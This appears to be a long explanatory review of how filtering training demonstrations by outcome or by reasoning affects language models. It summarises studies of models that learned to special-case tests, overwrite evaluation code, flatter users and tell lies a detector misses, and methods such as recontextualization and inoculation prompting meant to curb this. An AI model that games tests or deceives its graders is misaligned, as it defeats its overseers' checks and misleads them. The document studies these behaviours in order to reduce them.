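Models that rarely cheated had seldom reasoned about the tests, so they had more to learn from the reasoning in the examples than from the honest answers. Models that often cheated already reasoned about the tests constantly, so they mainly learned to answer honestly. This fits the results for GPT-4o and the two GPT-4.1 models. If the explanation is right, much longer training on the honest examples might eventually reduce cheating in both kinds of model, because they would become less and less likely to cheat after reasoning about the tests.

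### Turner's view of reward

Turner, who suggested the experiment, connects the result to an argument he has made since 2022: "What reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it". He thinks people often misunderstand training because they picture reward as a filter that lets only good behaviour through, or as a prize that the model tries to win. Two developers could reward the same answers and still end up with different models, if different reasoning led to those answers.

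This is an argument for filtering demonstrations by process. A model learns something different from a correct program written after a plan to fool the tests than from the same program written after thinking only about the problem.

The experiment shows that a model trained on written reasoning about tests later reasons and acts more in that way. This is a narrower claim than Turner's, which is about the computations inside the model that produced the text. Training makes the text more likely through whatever change to the network is easiest, and that change does not necessarily strengthen the computation that first produced the text.

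Another objection is that researchers had worried long before 2022 about models that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons. But in most of those scenarios, the bad motive helps the model earn its reward. Thinking about the wrong tests didn't help GPT-4o-mini write honest programs, yet the model picked up the habit anyway.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main experiment used 146 examples of a single kind of task, and the researchers caution that the effect may not appear elsewhere. They first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. That version needed no judge to identify the cheats, so undetected cheats in the training data probably don't explain the effect.

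The filter might also have favoured problems on which cheating is difficult. On such a problem, talking about a cheat may be the most dishonest thing a model can do, so a set made up mostly of these examples could still push it towards cheating. Taking ten attempts at each problem reduces this risk. Even if GPT-4o-mini cheated in 90% of its attempts at some problem, the chance of at least one honest attempt in ten would be

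1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

so most of the tempting problems should have stayed in the set.

A more serious gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the reasoning would not fully explain the increase. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning.

The missing test matters because a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. The AI company Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model that favored a particular animal generated sequences of numbers. Training a second copy of the original model on those numbers increased its preference for the animal. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The prompt that urged GPT-4o-mini to cheat could have left a similar hidden signal in its honest programs.

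Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested for subliminal learning by training other models on the same data, assuming that a hidden signal would not transfer to a different base model. The extra cheating did transfer, so they concluded that subliminal learning was not the only cause, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini. The test is weaker than it looked at the time, because *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes some transfer between different models. Azarbal later commented that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning were probably both involved.

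Removing the suspicious traces would show how much a process filter helps. Azarbal guessed that halving the share of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The guess for GPT-4o-mini is lower because that model could also pick up hidden signals from its own data. A related experiment by other researchers gives some support for this. According to Azarbal, stricter filters on the reasoning reduced the misbehaviour there but did not eliminate it.

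If hidden signals play a part, a developer can't rely on reading the examples, however carefully. It is safer to avoid collecting demonstrations under a prompt that encourages cheating, or at least to treat even the honest ones as suspect.

### Does this explain cheating by deployed models?

The researchers think developers almost certainly don't train models this way, since they have little reason to urge a model to cheat, keep its honest answers and then delete the instruction. The researchers' broader worry is that any training that makes a model reason more about cheating could make it cheat more, however accurately the developer identifies cheats.

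Other causes are possible even with flawless scoring. Azarbal has suggested that a model rewarded for persistence on well-scored tasks might carry that persistence too far on a task it cannot solve honestly.

In human demonstrations, the risk is greatest when people write down their reasoning as they work. Someone under pressure to meet a target might describe several ways to fake the result before doing the job properly, and an outcome filter would keep the whole record.

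### Swapping the prompts the other way

If honest answers can teach cheating when the developer removes a bad instruction, a similar swap might teach honesty. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that does this:

1. The model answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, such as an instruction to be honest with the user.
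2. The developer scores the answers in the usual way, even if the scoring has flaws.
3. The developer replaces the prompt with one that is more permissive, such as an instruction to lie, and trains the model on the scored answers as if they had been responses to that prompt.

An honest answer teaches the model to be honest even when it has permission to lie, while a lie that fooled the scoring teaches it to lie only when asked. The training never rewards lying after an instruction to be honest. A neutral prompt can replace the permissive one, provided the original prompt discouraged the misbehaviour.

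Recontextualization is meant for cases where a developer knows roughly what is wrong with the scoring but can't fix it. For example, human raters tend to favour answers that flatter them, and developers have no obvious way to collect ratings without this bias.

### Results

Azarbal and colleagues report that the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: exploiting stated grading criteria, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the code that evaluates a program, and flattering the user. All the training answers came from AI models.

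To study the first kind, the researchers used requests in which the user announces a crude way of grading the answer, such as counting keywords. They took 50 answers per request from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. When generation and training used the same prompt, the model exploited the criteria more than before, even if that prompt told it not to. When the researchers discouraged exploitation during generation and encouraged it during training, an AI judge's score for exploitation fell by 0.34 on a ten-point scale. Answer quality remained high, at about 9.2 out of 10.

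The second kind closely resembles the original experiment. Each programming problem had three visible tests, and the first was always wrong. The researchers selected solutions by how many tests they passed. Ordinary training raised the cheating rate to as much as 33%. With recontextualization, the best version cheated on about 11% of problems and solved more than 53% correctly.

To study flattery, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward for both good answers and flattery. Recontextualization made the model flatter less without lowering the quality of its answers. It scored about 16.5 on the researchers' measure of the behaviour they wanted, compared with 15.5 for ordinary training.

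A general instruction to exploit the grading criteria worked better than one that named the specific trick. This is encouraging for developers, who may not know in advance how a model will cheat. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports a less encouraging case where the only effective prompt was based heavily on the one that had generated the data. Complex misbehaviour may therefore need a detailed prompt, which a developer can write only after identifying the misbehaviour.

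### A caution from the lie detector

An early account of the project included a fifth test, in which a detector caught 70% of a model's lies. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers automatically, to rank undetected lies highest. It learned from data that gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. A random lie would earn an average of

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

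which is much worse than telling the truth. But a model can do better by learning to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the deception rate by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the researchers asked for honesty during generation and used a neutral prompt during training, the rate fell by 1.7 points.

They later found that much of this success came from a side effect of using GRPO, which ignores an answer if its probability has shifted too far. Swapping the prompts shifted many answers past that limit, so the model learned less from the flawed reward. Swapping in random instructions worked about as well. They have since recommended a different calculation that avoids the problem.

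They also tried a detector that caught 95% of lies, to see whether recontextualization does harm when the scoring is already good.

| Training | Deceptive answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The difference in deception between the two methods could be due to chance, but recontextualization also earned less reward. A developer who isn't sure whether the scoring is flawed therefore takes a small risk by using recontextualization.

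### Costs

Recontextualization trains a model on answers that don't match the instructions. In the lie-detector test, most of the answers were truthful at the start, but some versions of the training paired every answer with an instruction to lie. A model could learn from this to ignore instructions. In the flattery experiment, recontextualization led to scores about 2% lower than ordinary training did on a test of following precise instructions.

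The method also makes it harder to get a model to misbehave on request. This is usually welcome, but a developer may sometimes need a model to cheat, for example to look for loopholes in a test. Azarbal and colleagues also suspect that the benefit could fade over long training runs, though they have not seen this happen.

Cheats that a model produces despite the discouraging prompt may be especially harmful to learn from, because the model may write that it knows it shouldn't cheat, and training would strengthen that reasoning too. Inoculation prompting, which helped in Countdown-Code, avoids this in reinforcement learning because the model already has permission to cheat when it produces the answers. Its cheats are more likely to be a response to that permission, and therefore more likely to stop when the developer removes it. Azarbal accepts this as a clear explanation of why inoculation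 prompting might sometimes work better.

### Evidence from inoculation prompting

Researchers have studied inoculation prompting more widely than recontextualization, and their results are relevant to both because each method trains a model under a permissive prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

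The misbehaviour may remain in the model and return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code presented as educational material. The models seemed well behaved in ordinary tests, but when the test prompt also had an educational framing, an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt.

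Recontextualized models did better in this respect. Azarbal and colleagues found that they misbehaved more under prompts that encouraged misbehaviour than under neutral prompts, but recontextualization also outperformed ordinary training by the most under the encouraging prompts. Recontextualization had trained the models to behave well under such prompts, whereas inoculation prompting often trains a model to misbehave under them.

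It is also unclear how much the meaning of the permissive prompt matters. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* re-examines seven experiments and finds that, in some of them, an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the direction Venus spins, had part of the same effect. A model can learn to show a behaviour mainly when a sentence it saw in training is present, so the behaviour seems to disappear when the sentence is removed. This can suppress wanted skills as well as misbehaviour. When the researchers varied the wording of the inoculation prompts, the wanted behaviour often returned, but so did much of the unwanted behaviour.

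Azarbal reports similar results with irrelevant prompts in a couple of the recontextualization experiments. But in the test with announced grading criteria, prompts that permitted exploitation prevented it and irrelevant prompts did not, so the prompts' meaning mattered in at least that test.

### When direct filtering works

Removing cheats can still be effective if the developer keeps the original prompt. In Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's comparison, the model trained on honest solutions with the original prompt cheated less. In the Countdown-Code experiment with clean demonstrations, nobody had urged o4-mini to cheat, which may be why its honest solutions were safe to learn from.

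Reinforcement learning experiments also suggest that direct methods can work. In *Steering RL Training*, the model Qwen3-4B could earn its reward by overwriting the function that tested its programs, and it learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares ways of preventing this, including penalties for detected cheats and inoculation prompting. The best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, inoculation prompting only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

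Flattery and subtle deception are harder to detect than an overwritten test, and penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide it. Changing the prompt could be most useful in these cases, but its effects are also hardest to check there.

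## Mathematics: right answers from bad reasoning, wrong answers that still teach

A computer can check the answer to most school maths problems without reading the steps. Since 2022, developers have used this check to decide which solutions a language model should learn from. The check accepts some solutions with bad reasoning and rejects others that are sound until a late mistake. AI models wrote most of the demonstrations in this section, but two experiments also used solutions written by people.

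### STaR

Language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning first, but in 2022 few datasets contained written reasoning to learn from. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce its own:

1. Show the model about ten problems with worked reasoning, then have it reason through thousands more.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, give it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep this reasoning too if it succeeds, but delete the hint.
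4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat with the new model until it stops improving.

The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it scored 72.5% with STaR and 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning. A model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-J scored only 10.7% with STaR and 5.8% when trained without reasoning. The kept reasoning covered 28.7% of GSM8K's training problems, so the model learned nothing from the rest, which were presumably the hardest.

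Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. How much better it is depends on how easily bad reasoning can reach the right answer. The table applies the filtering formula from the warehouse example, assuming that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer. The 2% in the last row is invented.

| Type of answer | Chance that an unsound attempt is right | Unsound share kept if half of attempts are sound | Unsound share kept if a tenth are sound |
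|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| One of five options | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| A number | 2% | 2% | 15% |

The filter is least reliable on hard problems, where few attempts are sound. Zelikman and colleagues found typical examples of bad reasoning in CommonsenseQA, where the model sometimes just asserted that its chosen answer had the property the question asked for. Raising the sampling temperature to collect more varied attempts produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps became meaningless. They considered filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for tasks where guessing is easy.

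Step 3 is risky because a model that knows the answer can justify it instead of deriving it. NVIDIA's labelling procedure for driving clips tries to prevent the same kind of hindsight. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave four newer models the right answers and found no consistent improvement in their reasoning. When the models had to spot faulty steps, 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it does not show how training on such reasoning affects a model.

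Researchers still use STaR as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often worsens a model's calibration, the match between how confident the model is and how often it is right. This may be partly because a model that learns only from successes has few examples of when to doubt itself.

### Two error rates for school problems

Uesato and colleagues measured how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 GSM8K problems in two main ways. The first used STaR's filter without the hints. The model attempted each problem 96 times, and the researchers kept every attempt with the right answer. The second trained the model to imitate the solutions that people had written for GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues class this as process-based training because the human solutions show each step.

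Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave the most common answer. For 200 problems that a model had answered correctly, people read one of its solutions to each problem and looked for major mistakes. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

| Training data | Wrong answers | Bad reasoning behind right answers |
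|---|---|---|
| Model's own attempts, filtered by answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |

Two people rated each solution. The low end of each range counts only the mistakes that both raters found, and the high end counts those that either found. The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At the middle of each range, the model trained on human solutions got the right answer by sound reasoning on about 69% of problems, compared with 61% for the other model. That difference is several times larger than the difference in how often the two models got the right answer.

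In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer of 12. This explanation could easily confuse a pupil, but a filter that checks only the final answer would keep it.

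The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because the source of the training solutions changed too. It does not show what would happen if a developer filtered human solutions by answer, or a model's solutions by their steps. For the filtered version, Uesato and colleagues also picked whichever of five training rounds made the fewest errors on the test problems, which may make that version look slightly better than it is.

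They came closer to testing the filter alone when they further trained the model that had learned from human solutions, using only its own solutions that reached the right answer. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but bad reasoning did not change significantly, going from 11.4% to 12.1%.

The answer filter is much cheaper. It needs only the final number for each problem, while imitation needs a full written solution.

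### A scorer trained on answers that learned to judge steps

Uesato and colleagues also trained scoring models to pick the best of the 96 solutions, one on whether each solution's final answer was right and another on human judgements of each step. For solutions written by the model that imitated people, the answer-trained scorer cut bad reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, and the step-trained scorer cut it to 3.5%.

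The answer-trained scorer did this well because it had mostly learned to judge steps. Its ratings agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer and compare it with the one given.

This offers a way to improve an outcome filter without paying people to grade steps. When the researchers chose training solutions with the answer-trained scorer instead of checking the answers directly, bad reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Both figures come from models that also used a scorer to pick their final solutions.

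Sounder reasoning also made unreliable answers easier to detect. Skipping the 30% of problems on which the system's scorer was least confident cut the error rate to about a fifth for the models trained on human solutions, but only to about a third for the model trained on filtered answers.

Uesato and colleagues warn that maths is a favourable case for judging by results, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later found that, in maths, a scorer trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, and likewise left open how far this extends to other fields.

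### PROF: filtering by answers and steps together

Harder problems leave more room for errors in reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the AI model Claude check the reasoning in 2,000 solutions by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flaws in 26% of the solutions that reached the correct answer. No person checked these judgements, and Ye and colleagues call such audits approximate.

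In one problem, the solver must find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, using a balance as few times as possible. A model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. These pairs would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so the conclusions the model drew from the weighing were worthless. Its final answer of two weighings was still correct.

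Their filter, PROF, works during reinforcement learning:

1. The model makes more attempts at each problem than the training will use.
2. A separate scoring model rates every step, and PROF averages the ratings for each attempt. It marks down attempts with only one step or too many.
3. PROF separates the right answers from the wrong ones and aims to keep equal numbers of both.
4. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the best steps. Among the wrong answers, one version keeps those with the worst steps, and another chooses at random.
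5. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

PROF keeps the wrong answers with the worst steps because reinforcement learning pushes a model away from everything in a failed attempt, including the good steps. If PROF drops the failed attempts with good reasoning, training does less damage to the model's good reasoning.

When PROF discarded the lower-rated half of the correct solutions, it removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. If 26 of 100 correct solutions were flawed, PROF would remove about 17 flawed solutions and 33 sound ones. About 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed, so PROF is a fairly weak process filter.

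It still improved accuracy. The table shows average scores on five sets of maths problems.

| Model | Reward for answers only | Step ratings added to the reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, worst wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

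Adding the step ratings to the reward made every model worse, because the models learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised their average rating. Under PROF, padding could at most help a solution stay in the training set and did not increase its reward, so the scorer's mistakes did less harm when it was used as a filter. Llama's writing differed from the scorer's training data, and for that model, the version that also used the ratings to choose which wrong answers to keep did slightly worse than training without a filter.

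PROF also had a small effect on the reasoning. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on answers alone, Claude found flaws in 8% of its correct test solutions, compared with 6% when it was trained with PROF. Both rates are far below the 26% measured before reinforcement learning. That earlier figure came from different problems, so the comparison is not exact, but training on answers alone probably improved the reasoning a good deal. This fits the view of Uesato and colleagues that good reasoning and right answers go together more closely in maths than elsewhere.

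### Wrong solutions that taught more than human ones

PROF uses wrong answers only as examples of what to avoid. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had models imitate them.

They compared three kinds of demonstration: correct solutions written by people, solutions by the model Gemma-2-27B that ended in the right answer, and solutions by the same model that ended in a wrong one. They fine-tuned smaller models on each kind, and the table gives the best accuracy each model reached during training. MATH is a set of competition problems, and Countdown is the number puzzle from the Countdown-Code experiments.

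| Test | Model | Human solutions | Gemma's, right answer | Gemma's, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama, 8 billion | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH | Gemma, 2 billion | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma, 9 billion | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| Countdown | Gemma, 2 billion | – | 36% | 16% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on human solutions in every comparison in the table. All three models tested on short Python programs also learned more from programs that failed a test than from programs written by humans. Models still learned more from right answers than from wrong ones on MATH, on the Python programs, and especially on Countdown, which has no human solutions.

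A likely reason is that many of the wrong solutions are mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions by each of two models and found only minor problems in six of one model's and seven of the other's. A model can still learn how to set up equations from a solution that sets them up correctly and then multiplies wrongly in the last line. Wrong Countdown solutions are less likely to be useful in this way, because a solution has to find one exact combination of numbers.

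They also read ten solutions with right answers from each model and found fundamental flaws in four of one model's and two of the other's. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. For the programs with only one maths course, the model chose one more course from the remaining three when it should have chosen two. There are three ways to choose either one or two courses from three, so the model still got the correct total of nine. If there had been four remaining courses instead of three, the same mistake would have given a wrong answer.

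Sound reasoning steps still matter. The researchers had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false claims, and mixed these with its correct solutions. They then trained the smallest Gemma model on the mixtures and tested it on the MATH benchmark.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as a set in which a quarter of the solutions were nonsense. An answer check can't distinguish ordinary wrong solutions from nonsensical ones, but a filter based on the steps could keep the ordinary ones and drop the nonsense.

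The advantage over human solutions is harder to interpret. The best score during a training run can exaggerate a difference, as it did in one of the robot experiments. Some training sets were also small, with 594 solutions of each kind for GSM8K. The set of wrong solutions covered only problems that the large model sometimes failed, so its problems were probably harder than those in the other sets, and harder problems may teach more.

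On MATH, the models seem to have learned very little from the human solutions. After training on them, the small Gemma model and Llama scored 17% and 19%, the same as they did without fine-tuning when their prompts included four worked examples. Another training set could therefore beat the human solutions by teaching the models only a little. A stronger small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 53% of the MATH problems before any fine-tuning and gained little from any of the sets.

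### All 1,000 traces or the 421 correct ones

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion while trying to make models reason more briefly. A reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote a reasoning trace for each of 1,000 difficult problems. The researchers tested how much of each trace a plainer model needed to reach the right answer, and kept only that much. If the plainer model failed even with hints from the trace, they kept the whole trace. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model on the result.

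Only 421 of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer. The table compares training on these 421 with training on all 1,000, using two contests for school students.

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| The 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning can matter more than the correctness of the answer, but their evidence is thin. Each contest has only 30 problems, and the models trained on the two sets differ by two problems on one contest and six on the other. Elsewhere in the paper, the full method scores 32.7% on HMMT 2025, slightly below the 33.3% for the correct traces alone. Training on either set also lowered the model's AIME score substantially, so the comparison there shows only which set lowered it less.

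The larger set might have produced better results only because it was larger. Training on 421 traces chosen at random would have settled this, but Fan and colleagues did not do so. They varied the number of traces for another model, which scored 52.5% on an earlier AIME with 1,000 traces and 50.0% with either 500 or 200. Size may therefore matter less than which traces the filter removed.

Filtering for correct answers removed mainly long attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens (pieces of text) in the full set and 8,300 in the set with only correct answers. A model trained only on the short, successful attempts has few examples of persistence on difficult problems to learn from. But a long trace can also be repetitive, and the experiment does not separate useful persistence from repetition.

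In Fan and colleagues' formula, every training example ends with the correct answer, whatever answer the reasoning reached. If they followed it throughout, the model learned from faulty reasoning without learning to give wrong answers.

An outcome filter removes different problems for different demonstrators. In their review of reasoning data, Li and colleagues point out that the same problem can be too hard for one model, useful for a second and too easy for a third. A developer could keep more of the hard problems by collecting more attempts at them. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, 100 attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one correct solution. However, the rare successes on such problems are also the most likely to be lucky, as the table of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions shows.

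### Splicing hints into failed attempts

A developer can also repair a failed attempt instead of keeping or discarding it whole. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SPLICE that repairs an attempt while the demonstrator, a large reasoning model, is still writing it. A second model, the tutor, has a correct solution written by a person.

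1. The tutor breaks the human solution into steps.
2. The demonstrator reasons until it has written a complete solution, and the tutor checks it.
3. If the solution is wrong, the tutor finds the last paragraph of reasoning that made progress and deletes everything after it.
4. The tutor adds a hint, reworded to sound like the demonstrator's own thinking, and the demonstrator continues from there.
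5. The hints become more revealing if the demonstrator stays stuck, and less so once it makes progress. At the lowest level, a hint names the next goal. At the highest, it carries out the step that the demonstrator can't manage.

The demonstrator tended to ignore hints in its reasoning, either by ending the reasoning immediately or by starting the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and returning to its old approach. The researchers therefore prevented it from stopping or using such words for a short stretch after each hint.

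They ran SPLICE on 2,500 contest problems, some with numerical answers and some that asked for proofs. It produced 2,130 acceptable traces, 768 of which the demonstrator had written without help. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, the student, on different sets and tested it on 90 AIME problems and 45 proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof scored out of 7.

| Training traces | Number | AIME | Average proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more |
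|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts without a tutor | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Only the correct ones | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE traces without defective ones | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Training on only the correct attempts did no better on AIME than training on all of them, and slightly better on proofs, even though the filtered set was less than a third the size. Correct traces may therefore have been more useful for training, on average, than incorrect ones. The filter's disadvantage was that it removed every trace from the problems the demonstrator had failed. Comparing the filtered set with 768 traces chosen at random would show how much the correctness of an answer matters by itself.

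Training on the cleaned SPLICE set raised AIME scores by 3.9 percentage points over training on the unfiltered attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.9. Training on the full SPLICE set raised them by only one point, which could be chance. The cleaning removed 6% of the data, 121 traces with visible defects, mostly from a step that shortened overlong reasoning. Removing these traces doesn't change which answers are right, so the cleaning worked as a process filter.

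The gain cannot be credited to the failed attempts alone, because the tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was stronger than both the demonstrator and the student, and its hints drew on human solutions. Training a student on the failed attempts cut off after the last useful paragraph, with no hint or continuation, would show how much the sound beginnings contributed. FailPatch found that the sound beginnings of failed robot runs can be useful.

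The student trained on the cleaned set also picked up a habit from the hints. It wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, although it no longer had a tutor. Its word choices became less predictable just after these passages, as if it were trying a new approach. Mahdavi and colleagues have not shown that this habit causes the higher scores. In a further set, they removed traces in which the demonstrator had received the strongest hints without making progress. The student trained on this set finished more of its proofs without getting stuck in repetition.

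### Correct human solutions that a model would not write

Filtering by final answer doesn't improve the human solutions in GSM8K and MATH, because people have already verified them. Yet small models learned less from these solutions than from a larger model's incorrect ones. Chandra and colleagues think this is because human solutions differ too much from what a model would write.

At the start of training on MATH, the smallest Gemma model had an average loss of 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on Gemma-27B's correct ones. Loss here is −log p for each piece of text, so the typical probabilities were 42% and 57%. Training changes a model most where it gave the text a low probability, and in a human solution that may be due to style or skipped steps that have little to do with the mathematics. This effect can be strong. The SPLICE hints made up only about 4% of the training text but accounted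 for a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss.

To test the idea, Chandra and colleagues told Gemma-27B to rephrase the human solutions without changing or adding any reasoning. On MATH, this raised the smaller Gemma model's score from 17% to 20% and the larger one's from 30% to 37%, the larger model's best result from any training set. However, rephrasing lowered the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, by only 3%. Gemma-27B may also have filled in some skipped steps despite its instructions, and those added steps would help a student model for a different reason.

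A result in *Hint Tuning* also fits the idea. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same 1,000 traces from outside sources, apparently written by DeepSeek-R1. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 59.3% to 51.4%. The other three models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, all improved, the largest from 51.6% to 57.2%. But the Qwen model also started with the highest score, so its score had the furthest to fall.

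Similarity can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's nonsensical solutions were as predictable to the student as Gemma's correct ones, but the student learned far less from them. SPLICE traces with hints were less predictable than the demonstrator's unaided traces, at least to the demonstrator's underlying model, but adding them to the training set still improved the student.

Human solutions don't always do badly, either. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, training on them led to about as many right answers as training on the model's own filtered attempts, and probably to better reasoning. That model was much larger than those Chandra and colleagues trained, so it may have coped better with unfamiliar writing. The alternative to human solutions was also weaker, because the model learned from its own attempts instead of a larger model's.

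Some human explanations are poor. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations of CommonsenseQA answers. These raters were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to those that people had written for an earlier dataset. The researchers took this as a sign that it is hard to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that the model reasoned as well as a human.

A developer with correct human solutions can therefore rephrase them or use them as a reference for judging other solutions. Rephrasing takes little effort, but something must then check the reasoning as well as the answer. SPLICE's tutor and the people who graded steps for Uesato and colleagues both used correct solutions as a reference, which helps to identify good reasoning without requiring the student to imitate how the solutions are written.

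Filtering human solutions with a step-scoring model is riskier. Ye and colleagues warn that a scorer biased towards certain patterns of reasoning, or certain languages, could remove valid but unusual solutions. An original human proof could get a low rating even though it contains a method that the model being trained would never have found by itself.

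## Software agents trained on runs graded step by step

An AI agent doing office work may search the web, open files and call other programs over many turns, so it has many chances to make a mistake and still succeed. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded such runs turn by turn and tested whether using the grades to select training data gave better data than selecting by success alone. AI models produced all the demonstrations in this section.

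ClawTrack, developed at the Chinese technology company Meituan, is mainly a benchmark of 320 tasks in eight fields, including finance, law and travel. Agents work with simulated services such as email and calendars. In one task, the agent must reconcile a month's sales from three conflicting files.

### How ClawTrack scores a turn

The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 grades each turn from 0 to 1 on aim (whether it serves the task), efficiency (whether it avoids wasted effort), use of information (whether it draws on what the agent has already found), and checking (whether the agent checks its results). Instructions for each task describe what earns each grade. In the sales task, reading all three files at once earns a high grade for efficiency, while inventing figures without opening the files earns the lowest grade for aim. Human experts wrote the instructions for 40 tasks, and Claude wrote the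 rest using those as examples.

The four grades combine as follows:

turn score = aim × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking)

The process score of a run is the average over its turns.

In one run, an agent had to find a university experiment and calculate the volume of a fish bag described in it. Its first turn was a precise web search, which earned 1.0 for aim, 0.9 for efficiency, 1.0 for use of information and 0.5 for checking:

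1.0 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86

On its third turn, the agent opened an irrelevant page. Its grades fell to 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which gave the turn a score of 0.066. The agent then found the right page and answered correctly. Its process score over six turns was 0.66, and it would have been 0.78 without the third turn.

Averaging makes a bad turn count for less in a longer run. If the other turns averaged 0.78, the same detour would lower the score of a 20-turn run only to 0.74. A run with one reckless action could therefore score well, much as averaging almost hid a defect in one phase of a robot demonstration.

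### How many successes are lucky

Another run achieved a perfect result with a process score of only 0.38. The agent made irrelevant searches from the fifth turn to the twelfth, then stumbled on the answer. The grader repeatedly gave these turns 0.3 for aim, which limits a turn's overall score to 0.3. An outcome filter would keep the whole run, including the eight aimless turns.

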